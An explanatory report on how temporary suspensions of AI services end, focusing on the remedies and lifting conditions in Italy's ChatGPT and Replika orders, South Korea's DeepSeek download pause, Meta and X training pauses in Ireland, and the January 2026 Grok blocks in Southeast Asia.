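# How temporary AI suspensions end: demanded remedies and conditions for lifting

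## What a temporary suspension is and the ways it can end

Regulators, legislatures and companies sometimes stop an AI system, or one use of it, and describe the stop as temporary. The system may return within weeks, or the stop may be extended indefinitely. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI took its chatbot ChatGPT offline in Italy. The chatbot was available there again on 28 April, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). In June 2020 Amazon announced that police could not use its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. The following May it extended the stop "until further notice", according to Inquirer's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

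The power to stop a system comes from different sources. The Garante relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows an authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data temporarily or permanently. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026, after users made sexualised fake images of real people with it. All three governments had blocked platforms before over pornography and gambling, and Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* attributes their speed to that experience. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court to stop X, Musk's social network, from training Grok on EU users' public posts, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026)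 recounts. Amazon needed no legal power because it was stopping its own customers, and it could start again whenever it liked.

### Terms

- A *suspension* is an order, agreement or decision that stops an AI system or use and that its author presents as temporary. Example: South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads of the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek on 15 February 2025.
- A *moratorium* is a suspension of a whole class of uses rather than of one product. Example: Amazon shut police out of Rekognition but kept it open to groups that search for trafficking victims, as it set out in Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*.
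- A *remedy* is a change that the suspended party must make. Example: the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required an age gate that turns away anyone who enters an age under 18.
- A *lifting condition* is what must be true, or what someone must do, before the authority ends the suspension. Example: Malaysia's communications regulator would keep Grok blocked until effective safeguards protected women and children, as Yusof (2026), in *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*, reported.
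- A *sunset date* is a date on which a suspension expires unless someone renews it. Example: Amazon's moratorium would have run out on 10 June 2021, according to the civil liberties group ACLU (2021).
- A *reimposition power* is the authority's stated right to restore the suspension if the promised remedies fail. Example: when Indonesia's communications ministry let Grok return, an official warned that it would not hesitate to ban the service again, as ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported.

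The first definition has to cover both agreements and orders because it is often hard to tell which took place. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) reported that the South Korean regulator suspended the downloads. The Associated Press (AP) account, published by PBS News as *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025), reported that DeepSeek itself paused them while it worked with the authorities. This difference matters little for how the suspension could end, since in both accounts the app could return only once the regulator's concerns were addressed.

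A suspension with a sunset date ends on that date even if nobody acts, whereas one with a lifting condition continues until the condition is met. Amazon's first announcement had only a sunset date. The company hoped that Congress would write rules within the year, but the moratorium would have expired whether or not Congress acted. Microsoft adopted a lifting condition in the same weeks. According to AI Business (2021), it held off selling facial recognition to police until regulations were in place, which Microsoft could not bring about on its own.

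Lifting conditions also vary in how specifically they state what the suspended party must do. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Garante's stop was at first to last until ChatGPT respected privacy law. That condition did not list specific steps for OpenAI to complete. Twelve days after the stop order, the Garante replaced the condition with seven measures and a deadline of 30 April.

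### Four exit paths

The exit path is the way a suspension ends. In *compliance and lifting*, the suspended party makes or promises changes, and the authority lifts the suspension because of them. This is how ChatGPT returned to Italy, Grok to Southeast Asia, and the DeepSeek app to South Korea.

*Extension* means that whoever imposed the stop renews it or makes it permanent, or that the suspended party agrees to make it permanent. Amazon's moratorium is one example. Another is the Irish case against X, where the DPC's court proceedings ended in September 2024 because X agreed to suspend the disputed data processing permanently. Lawyers call this kind of binding promise to a court or regulator an undertaking.

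A suspension ends by *lapse or reversal* when its sunset date passes without renewal, or when a legislature, a court or the authority itself undoes it for reasons unrelated to the suspended party's conduct. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed. Amazon's moratorium would have lapsed too if the company had not extended it in the spring of 2021.

The last path is *withdrawal*, where the company leaves the market or drops the product instead of meeting the condition. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, left Canada while regulators there were investigating it. IBM's decision in 2020 to abandon general-purpose facial recognition was not a withdrawal in this sense, because no authority had suspended the product.

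Real cases do not always fit neatly into one path, but they can usually be classified by who took the last step and the reason they gave for it. The Philippines blocked Grok only from 16 to 21 January 2026. A deputy director of the country's cybercrime centre declared, "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied", in Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). The government department that lifted the block also acknowledged that it was relying on information from xAI. The case counts as compliance and lifting because the authority took the last step and cited particular changes, including tighter limits on prompts about real people, though a sceptic could say the government simply backed down. This classification describes how the suspension ended and does not assess the quality of the remedy.

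That rule needs a minimum requirement, or any authority could pass off a reversal as compliance by announcing that it was satisfied. A reasonable one is that the authority must name at least one change made after the suspension began. If it can name none, or only safeguards that existed beforehand, the ending is a reversal, however the authority describes it.

The same two questions sort out some other awkward cases:

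- OpenAI's disappearance from Italy in April 2023 was not a withdrawal, although the company itself pulled the service. Within about a week OpenAI had offered to cooperate and had asked the Garante to revoke the order. Going offline was its way of obeying while it negotiated.
- X gave the Irish regulator what it wanted, which sounds like compliance. But what X agreed to was a permanent stop to the disputed processing, so the path is extension.
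- Meta agreed with the DPC in June 2024 to pause its plans to train AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts from the EU, and resumed in May 2025 with new notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards. There was no order to lift. It was compliance all the same, because the training restarted on terms that Meta had changed under the regulator's pressure.
- Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, and the Cross-Border Data Forum puts this down to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR. That suspension has not taken any exit path yet.

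### Access, remedy and harm

News reports about the end of a suspension tend to conflate whether access returned, whether the company carried out the remedy, and whether the original harm stopped. Only access is easy to check from outside, and reports often treat its return as evidence that the other two happened.

For example, the AP's report on ChatGPT's return, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023), attributed the claim of compliance to OpenAI, but its headline stated the claim as fact. The Garante had demanded nine measures and made ChatGPT's return depend on seven. The other two, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, fell due in May, after the service was back. Even for the seven, the Garante's statement on the day of the return described a note in which OpenAI set out what it had done, as ANSA (2023) reported.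 Verification would require checking that the remedies exist and work, not just receiving the company's account of them. Some Italian users did post what appeared to be screenshots of the new age prompt and privacy links, so at least part of the remedy was visible to the public.

The campaign was due after access returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that the company had never launched it. The Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026 because it found that the case belonged to the Irish regulator. The court did not examine the allegation, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains.

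DeepSeek returned to South Korea's app stores on 28 April 2025, but the remedy was incomplete. DeepSeek had rewritten its privacy policy and added an opt-out, but the regulator had also told it to delete user prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine, a company in the ByteDance group. An official said the deletion had "not yet been verified", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

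Neither the start nor the end of DeepSeek's suspension coincided with any change in the harm that had led to it. The suspension covered only new downloads, and DeepSeek's website stayed open throughout. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* reported that DeepSeek told the regulator it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April. If that date is right, prompts could have kept going to Volcano Engine for almost eight weeks after the suspension began, and the transfers stopped more than two weeks before downloads resumed.

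### The main cases

The table lists eight stops. The months for the two Irish cases come from the Cross-Border Data Forum, and the other dates come from regulators' documents, news agencies and policy trackers.

| Who stopped what | Start | End | Exit path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: police use of Rekognition | June 2020 | None set; extended in May 2021 | Extension |
| Garante (Italy): ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | Compliance and lifting |
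| DPC (Ireland), by agreement: Meta's AI training on EU public posts | June 2024 | May 2025 | Compliance and lifting |
| DPC (Ireland), through the High Court: X's training of Grok on EU public posts | August 2024 | None; X agreed in September 2024 to make it permanent | Extension |
| Personal Information Protection Commission (South Korea): DeepSeek app downloads | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | Compliance and lifting, with remedies incomplete |
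| Communications ministry (Indonesia): Grok | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 (conditional return announced) | Compliance and lifting |
| Communications regulator (Malaysia): Grok | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | Compliance and lifting |
| Department of Information and Communications Technology (Philippines): Grok | 16 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | Compliance and lifting |

The Lowy Institute dates the Philippine announcement to 15 January, a day before the block took effect. Indonesia's ministry announced Grok's conditional return on 1 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026), but access may have resumed somewhat later.

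The six stops that ended in lifting lasted from five days in the Philippines to about eleven months for Meta. The three Grok blocks were the shortest, and in all three the authority lifted the block largely because of what the company had promised or confirmed. Malaysia's regulator, for instance, lifted its restriction after meeting with X and receiving confirmation from the company that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Lifting on a promise is probably quicker than lifting on proof, but the Grok blocks also concerned a single feature that xAI could restrict quickly, while the Meta pause concerned the legal basis for training a model at all.

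### Limits of the evidence

Eight cases is a small sample, and not all of them are independent. The three Grok blocks concern the same chatbot, scandal and month, and the company was presumably making much the same changes for all three governments, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

Most of the cases also involve consumer products and privacy law, where remedies are often visible to outsiders, such as a notice, a form or an age prompt. A regulator can quickly check for these online. The Meta and X cases are the closest to a halt in AI development because they stopped training, but the objection was to the data, not to what the resulting model might be able to do. None of the eight cases required a company to show that a model was safe. Conclusions about how long a stop lasts, or how readily a company complies, may therefore not apply well to a pause in training the most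 capable models.

Courts have tested very little of this. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts the Garante's 2024 decision against OpenAI as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe about the launch period of generative AI, but the Court of Rome annulled it. It remains undecided whether ChatGPT's original handling of personal data was lawful, which was the question behind the best-documented suspension.

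Well-publicised endings are almost certainly over-represented too. When a popular app comes back, the company, the regulator and the news agencies all have a reason to announce it. When a moratorium expires, nobody in particular has a reason to announce it, and a company that leaves a small market may prefer that nobody notices. The count of six liftings out of eight depends on which endings people recorded, so it doesn't give the odds that a suspended system returns.

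## How a regulator writes remedies: Italy's orders on ChatGPT and Replika

The Garante issued two orders on ChatGPT in spring 2023. The first stopped the service, and the second set out the changes OpenAI had to make to restore it.

### The stop order of 30 March

The Garante had four complaints, which it restated when it fined OpenAI in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI gave people no proper notice that it was collecting their data. It had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people. And OpenAI did not check ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13. Under the GDPR, a legal basis is one of six grounds that allow an organisation to process personal data. The relevant ones here are the person's consent, a contract with them, and "legitimate interest", where an organisation relies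 on its own reasons if they outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report on its steps, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. The Garante's president had issued the order alone, under an urgency procedure. Such an order lapses unless the four-member board confirms it within a month, according to the newspaper Il Foglio (2023). The board confirmed this one on 8 April, nine days after the president issued it, and it then no longer expired automatically.

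By that time the two sides were negotiating. OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, its managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April, and two letters followed. At a hearing a year later, OpenAI described a letter of commitments that had led to the second order. The remedies therefore probably included things the company had already said it would do, which would help explain how fast it did them.

### Nine measures of five kinds

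The nine measures in the order of 11 April fall into five kinds: information, tools for objecting or correcting, the legal basis for training, age checks, and a public campaign. The table keeps the Garante's numbering.

| Measure | Kind | Due | Could outsiders check it? | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice explaining the use of personal data in training, for users and non-users | Information | Before return | Yes | Yes |
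| 2. Tool for anyone in Italy to object to training on data from third parties | Objection and correction | Before return | The form, but not what OpenAI did with requests | Yes, as far as outsiders could see |
| 3. Tool to correct false output about a person, or erase the data if correction is impossible | Objection and correction | Before return | The form, and partly the result | Partly |
| 4. Link to the notice before registration and at first login | Information | Before return | Yes | Yes |
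| 5. Consent or legitimate interest, instead of contract, as the basis for training on users' data | Legal basis | Before return | The wording, but not its validity | Yes, on paper |
| 6. Opt-out for users from training on their chats | Objection and correction | Before return | The form, but not what OpenAI did with requests | Yes, as far as outsiders could see |
| 7. Age gate that relies on the age a user enters | Age checks | Before return | Yes | Partly |
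| 8. Plan for real age verification, with checks starting by 30 September | Age checks | After return (plan by 31 May) | The checks, but not the plan | Yes, though the first plan left the choice of method open |
| 9. Information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance | Public campaign | After return (15 May) | Yes | No |

The verdicts in the last column are based on comparing the order with OpenAI's letters, which the Garante summarised when it fined the company. The Garante itself formally found non-compliance with only one measure, the campaign.

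Outsiders could check much of this list, but mostly only that something existed. Anyone could open the objection form, but only OpenAI could see whether a request kept someone's data out of the next model. Measure 5 is even harder to check. OpenAI could comply by changing its stated legal basis for training on users' chats, and it did so by choosing legitimate interest. Whether legitimate interest covers such training is a legal question that can't be answered by looking at a website.

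### What OpenAI delivered before the return

The Garante set the stop order to end, without a further decision, as soon as OpenAI complied with measures 1 to 7. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had complied, and ChatGPT was back in Italy the same day, 17 days after the Garante listed the measures and 29 days after it ordered the stop. The Garante had asked OpenAI to report on its compliance but had not scheduled an inspection before the service returned. It could reimpose the stop if OpenAI carried out the measures badly.

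*Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reported that OpenAI had met several conditions. It mentioned a more visible privacy policy and opt-out form, and a new form for EU citizens who did not want OpenAI to train on their data. This account is accurate but incomplete, because OpenAI delivered less than the Garante asked for on two of the seven measures.

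The age gate is the clearer case. The Italian text of measure 7 required a gate that would exclude *minorenni* (people under 18). OpenAI's gate excluded only those under 13, and users from 13 to 17 could get in by confirming that they had a parent's consent. The wording may partly explain the difference, because the Garante's own English version used the phrase "underage users", which OpenAI could have read as users below its minimum age. The gate also followed the rule that measure 8 set for the later, stronger checks, which let teenagers in with parental consent. The Garante accepted the difference, and in 2024 it counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when calculating the fine.

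The other case is correction. OpenAI reported in April that it was still researching how to correct what its models generated about people, who could meanwhile send requests by email or through a form. The Garante had allowed erasure where correction was technically impossible. In November 2023 OpenAI said it fixed errors through further training where it could, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Someone who asked for their date of birth to be corrected might therefore find that ChatGPT no longer gave one.

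Some items on the list were not new. OpenAI said users had been able to refuse training on their chats by contacting support since the launch, and through an online form since February 2023. The tool for people who did not use ChatGPT is better evidence that the suspension changed something, because OpenAI confirmed at its hearing that it had introduced one only after the Garante intervened.

### What happened to the conditions due after the return

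The two measures due after the return went very differently.

For measure 8, OpenAI met the May deadline by submitting five possible methods of age verification, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, but did not choose one. The Garante replied in June that the company itself had to choose one by September. On 29 September, one day before checks were due to start, OpenAI named Yoti, a company that estimates a user's age from a selfie or reads it from an identity document. Yoti would pass on only a session number and the result of the check. After a short trial, OpenAI revised the methods and added a credit card option. The Garante's decision fining OpenAI does not criticise any of this.

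The campaign fell short of the Garante's order from the start. On 15 May, the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that *La Repubblica* had published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI had also bought space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, put up a web page and started on a video that it hoped to finish with the Garante. It had arranged nothing on radio or television and had not agreed the content with the Garante beforehand, although the order required both. The Garante objected three days later. OpenAI then offered to organise radio and television messages, but in June the Garante replied that the plans were below expectations and that OpenAI could not use its logo. OpenAI was therefore charged with failing to run the campaign the Garante had ordered, even though it had done some publicity.

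OpenAI argued that it had no marketing department, had only about a month, and had at worst misread the order. The Garante rejected this defence, and €5.68 million of the €15 million fine, nearly two fifths, was for breaching the campaign requirement alone. Another €9 million covered the missing legal basis, poor notice and lack of age checks, and €320,000 was for failing to report a data breach to the Garante. The Garante justified the campaign penalty partly by saying that the return of the service had depended on the campaign. This was a generous reading of its order, which had made lifting the stop conditional only on measures 1 to 7, and the campaign was not one of them.

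The national information campaign was the one measure that failed, although it was probably the easiest for outsiders to check because it was public. Timing explains this better than a lack of visibility does. By the middle of May OpenAI had its Italian users back, and the Garante could only threaten a fine or a new stop. It never reimposed the stop. Timing does not fully explain the failure, however, because OpenAI did deliver the age checks after the service returned. Those were a technical task that the company could carry out with a supplier, whereas the campaign needed the Garante's agreement and perhaps a good deal of money.

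### The training question, the fine and the court

The list left out the largest of the four complaints, which was about whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. Measure 5 covered only the legal basis for training on users' data, but OpenAI had built the models behind ChatGPT mostly from public web text, which by its own account made up more than 99% of the data in the first stage of training. The Garante did not require OpenAI to delete this data, retrain the models, or show that the training had been lawful before ChatGPT could return. It stated in the order that its inquiry would continue, so the omission was deliberate.

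The inquiry led to formal charges on 26 January 2024 and a fine, which the Garante decided on 2 November and announced on 20 December. The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, a narrower finding than headlines about illegal training would suggest. The earliest document OpenAI could produce was a draft dated 24 February 2023. OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and were using it as a service. The Garante answered that the law applied as soon as OpenAI offered them the service.

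The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a sufficient legal basis for the training. That question concerned a continuing infringement, and the Irish regulator, the DPC, was by then responsible for those. The Garante sent the complaint about false output to Ireland for the same reason. Even if the fine had stood, it would not have settled whether OpenAI could lawfully train on the web data.

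The Court of Rome, or Tribunale di Roma (2026), overturned the fine on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals with one lead authority, the regulator of the country where that establishment is. Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante's charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were over by that date. The judge disagreed, holding that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet taken a final decision when the lead authority changed. She relied mainly on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, and also noted that other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

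OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the judge accepted the first without examining the rest. The annulment removed the fine and a second information campaign, lasting six months, that the Garante had ordered to make up for the first campaign. The second campaign had been on hold since OpenAI filed its appeal, and the fine had been on hold since March 2025, against a guarantee for the full amount.

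The court's full reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, considers the ruling a procedural defeat for the Garante that is in practice a defeat on the merits. That description fits the financial outcome but could mislead readers about the law. A commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum questioned the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, but found the underlying breaches difficult to contest.

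The judgment did not annul the two orders of 2023, and the judge described the inquiry as legitimately opened. One exception she listed to the one-stop shop is the power of any national authority to take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection, but she found that it did not cover the fine. An authority outside Ireland may therefore still be able to stop a service quickly, but it may have no power to decide afterwards whether the service was lawful. The conditions it sets for lifting the suspension could then be the only remedy it obtains.

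### Replika

On 2 February 2023, two months before it issued the same kind of order against ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika is a companion chatbot that plays the part of a friend or romantic partner. The Garante was mainly worried about children and emotionally fragile people, because the app had no working age check and could give answers unsuitable for minors.

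The Garante suspended the Replika order on 22 June, nearly five months after issuing it. Its conditions were similar to those it had set for OpenAI, including an updated privacy notice and an age gate. Because the gate relied on the date of birth users entered, Luka also had to impose a waiting period to stop a refused child from immediately trying again with a different date.

In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. Most of the findings concerned the day of the stop, when Luka had identified no legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check ages. But the Garante had also run technical tests of the age checks Luka introduced after the stop and found them still deficient in several respects. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

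The two fines therefore provide different evidence about remedies. In the OpenAI decision, the Garante judged the company's conduct only up to 30 March 2023, apart from the campaign, and treated the later changes as mitigation without testing how well they worked. With Replika, it did test a remedy, and the remedy failed. That doesn't mean OpenAI's age gate was just as weak, but a company's report that it has installed one is not enough to show that it keeps children out. The Replika result also came almost two years after the Garante had eased the stop, which is a long time for children to be using an app with deficient checks. The Garante again left the training question for later.

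### Too harsh, then too soft?

One objection to the first ChatGPT order is that it came too fast. Il Foglio called the order the first of its kind and rather disruptive. On an Italian mailing list, Antonio (2023) complained that the order did not explain its urgency, and guessed that the reason was the data breach of 20 March. If the breach were the only reason, the order would look clearly disproportionate, because OpenAI counted 440 Italian users who may have been affected, while the order cut off a service with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

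It was not the whole reason, because the Garante's other complaints potentially concerned everyone in Italy with information on the web. The objection is harder to answer if it is about how the Garante acted. On 11 April the Garante used a GDPR power to demand changes by set deadlines. It already had that power on 30 March, so it could have sent the list first and stopped the service only if OpenAI missed the deadline.

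The second order attracts the opposite criticism, that the Garante retreated. On 30 March it objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for its training. Twelve days later it was prepared to let the company choose between two legal bases. It was also prepared to let ChatGPT return before the inquiry was finished, provided that users declared their age and OpenAI supplied a set of forms.

The usual reply to both criticisms is that the dated list produced changes within weeks, and it did, including the tool for non-users and the age gate. It is less certain how many of these changes required a suspension. OpenAI had begun drafting its data protection assessment in January 2023 and had updated its privacy policy on 14 March, so it would probably have made some improvements anyway, though more slowly. The method also depends on the company wanting to return. The Garante's order against the two companies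 behind DeepSeek, which Garante Privacy (2026) places at the start of its account of 2025, has produced no comparable set of changes.

The charge that the Garante retreated is largely right about training, but it is weak on notices and objection tools, because OpenAI made real changes to those before its users came back. Keeping ChatGPT offline until the training question was settled was an unattractive alternative. The Garante took 19 months from the stop to reach a decision, and waiting for the court's ruling would have kept the service offline for almost three years. The Garante could have asked for something in between, such as a dated legal justification for the original training as an eighth condition of return. OpenAI already had a draft assessment from February, so this would not have delayed the return by much, and the Garante would have learned in April 2023 that no such document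 existed from before the launch.

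## Lifting on promises: Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI

For ChatGPT, the Garante wrote the list of remedies itself. In the cases below, the company wrote much of the list as a commitment to the authority, and the service resumed largely because of that commitment.

When a suspension is lifted on promises, the company first describes what it has changed and what it still intends to change, in a letter, a plan or a meeting. The authority compares this with its original complaint and may test the product. It then announces the return, usually publishing a summary of the promises rather than the full document, and warns that it will act if the company breaks them. The company has to persuade the authority before the product returns, but after that the authority has to notice any breach and be willing to act on it, which is harder, particularly if it never tested the product.

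### Grok: three blocks and three returns

Malaysia's regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026, and X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to Bernama (2026), the MCMC objected that the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design, and the communications minister called them inadequate and pro forma. The MCMC blocked Grok two days after X's second reply.

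All three governments presented the blocks as a way to obtain changes. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, described the restrictions as conditional and corrective, and said access would return only once the companies had shown that they complied with local law and had built stronger preventive measures. The governments differed considerably in what they accepted as evidence.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
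|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Block ended | Conditional return announced 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| What the company gave | A letter to the minister on technical protections, restricted features, policy enforcement and incident response | Confirmation, after a meeting on 21 January, that safeguards were in place | A pledge to remove image manipulation and pornography from the local version |
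| Check announced before the return | None; the ministry promised tests afterwards | None beyond the meeting and X's confirmation | Officials said they had checked the safeguards, but gave no method or results |
| Stated response to a breach | Cutting access again | Firm action under existing law | Monitoring under existing cybercrime law |

**The Philippines.** The end of this block is best dated to 21 January, though news reports disagree because officials announced the return in stages. By 19 January, three days into the block, the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) said the immediate misuse had been resolved but did not describe the fixes, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026). The country's cybercrime centre, the CICC, announced on 21 January that access would return. Some reports instead use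 23 January, when DICT issued its formal statement. However, that statement dated the block from 16 to 21 January, as MEXC's *DICT lifts Grok ban after 'corrective actions' taken on explicit deepfake generation* (2026) reported, and Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* (2026) also gives 21 January.

Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues* (2026) reports that on 21 January the CICC and xAI had yet to hold a formal meeting to settle the terms and timeline of the return. Given the agency's date for the lifting, either the two met that same day or the block ended before they had agreed the terms.

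xAI's promise also seems to have become weaker. The CICC first reported that xAI's platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) gave a fuller version, in which xAI would leave out the manipulation features that allowed deepfakes and exclude all pornographic content from the Philippine version. DICT's later statement was milder, describing tighter restrictions on prompts about real people, stricter moderation and stronger enforcement of the rules for users. The two agencies may have been describing the same changes in different words, but a tighter filter is harder to verify because it has to be tested with many prompts, whereas anyone can check whether a feature has been removed.

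It is unclear whether the Philippine technical assessment covered the new safeguards. Newsbytes.PH reported that DICT lifted the block after an inter-agency technical assessment. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) instead describes that assessment as the reason for imposing the block. If the Daily Tribune is right, the only sign that anyone examined the safeguards is the CICC official's remark that his agency had checked and was satisfied. DICT also promised to monitor xAI's "self-policing" commitments, which suggests that it expected the company to do much of the checking.

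**Malaysia.** The MCMC's condition, effective safeguards, was stricter, and on 16 January it sent further guidance that required comprehensive content moderation and security mechanisms. The minister chaired a meeting with X's representatives on 21 January and told Parliament the next day that the app "can no longer be misused" to make sexually explicit or obscene images and videos. The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026) presented his statement as based on what the representatives had confirmed. By then the MCMC had logged 17 reports and complaints about Grok, so it had some evidence of the problem from outside the company, but it announced no comparable evidence that the problem was over.

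The Malaysian regulator, the MCMC, lifted the block on 23 January after what Bernama translated as "initial confirmation". Bernama reported that X had confirmed the required measures were already working on Grok, whereas Free Malaysia Today's *Access to Grok on X restored* (2026) reported a commitment to introduce additional measures. The MCMC had refused X's first letters because they did not address the tool's design. X's second response addressed it better, but still offered only assurances.

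The Indonesian ministry kept its block in place the longest. *Indonesia takes hard line against Musk over deepfakes* (Tanamal, 2026) reports that by 13 January X had already assured the ministry that users would not be able to use Grok for pornographic purposes and that X would act against accounts that misused it. The block stayed in place for almost three more weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access, but the Indonesian ministry announced its decision on the weekend of 31 January, and ANTARA reported that the ministry had only begun to process the restoration.

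Carmona (2026), in *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*, reports that X sent the minister a formal letter promising stronger technical protections, limits on certain features, better enforcement of internal policies, and procedures for responding to incidents. X also told the ministry that it had already restricted some features, as Newsday reported. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of digital supervision, called the letter the basis for an evaluation and promised that the ministry would keep testing every step X claimed to have taken.

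Of the three countries, only Indonesia expressly listed a new block among the consequences of a breach. Malaysia and the Philippines could presumably block Grok again, but their statements on restoring access mentioned only monitoring and existing law.

### What Grok could still do

X made its main public commitment on 14 January. It said it would stop Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X and would "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, so that users in countries where such images are illegal could not make them. Reporters and researchers tested Grok repeatedly over the following weeks.

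Reuters ran the most systematic of these tests, and Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to put the person into sexualised or humiliating poses. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks and a few days before Indonesia did, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

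The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the samples were so small that the drop could easily be due to chance. The reporters also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Competitors therefore already had the safeguard the governments wanted, which shows that it was technically feasible.

The Reuters result does not prove that X broke its promises in Southeast Asia. The testers were in countries where the geoblock may not have applied, so Grok might have refused requests in Jakarta that it accepted in London. The testers also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

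Other findings suggest that X reduced the problem most on its own platform, where it was easiest to see. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found a sharp drop there, with the figure it tracked below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce much more explicit images, including full nudity, and on 19 January the group was still finding images and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, that appeared to show minors. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported on 21 January, the day the Philippine block ended, that a think tank had found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content it had analysed from mid-January. That finding is weak evidence about consent, since adult content can also show invented people.

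Two days after Indonesia announced Grok's conditional return, ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) reported a test by the technology site The Verge. Grok appeared to have stopped undressing women in some cases, but it still undressed a male reporter in photographs he supplied to the Grok app, the website and the chatbot on X. If that pattern held generally, xAI had fixed only the part of the problem that had caused the scandal.

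The later record is better but still mixed. In April NBC News found dozens of nonconsensual sexualised images that users had posted on X over the previous month, and users had found ways around the safeguards, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire*. In June WIRED found that Grok was still hosting deepfakes of famous women. But researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced "undressing" images of real people, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported, and users were complaining online about the stricter moderation. xAI had probably acted on some of its promises, but it had not done everything it promised when the governments lifted their blocks.

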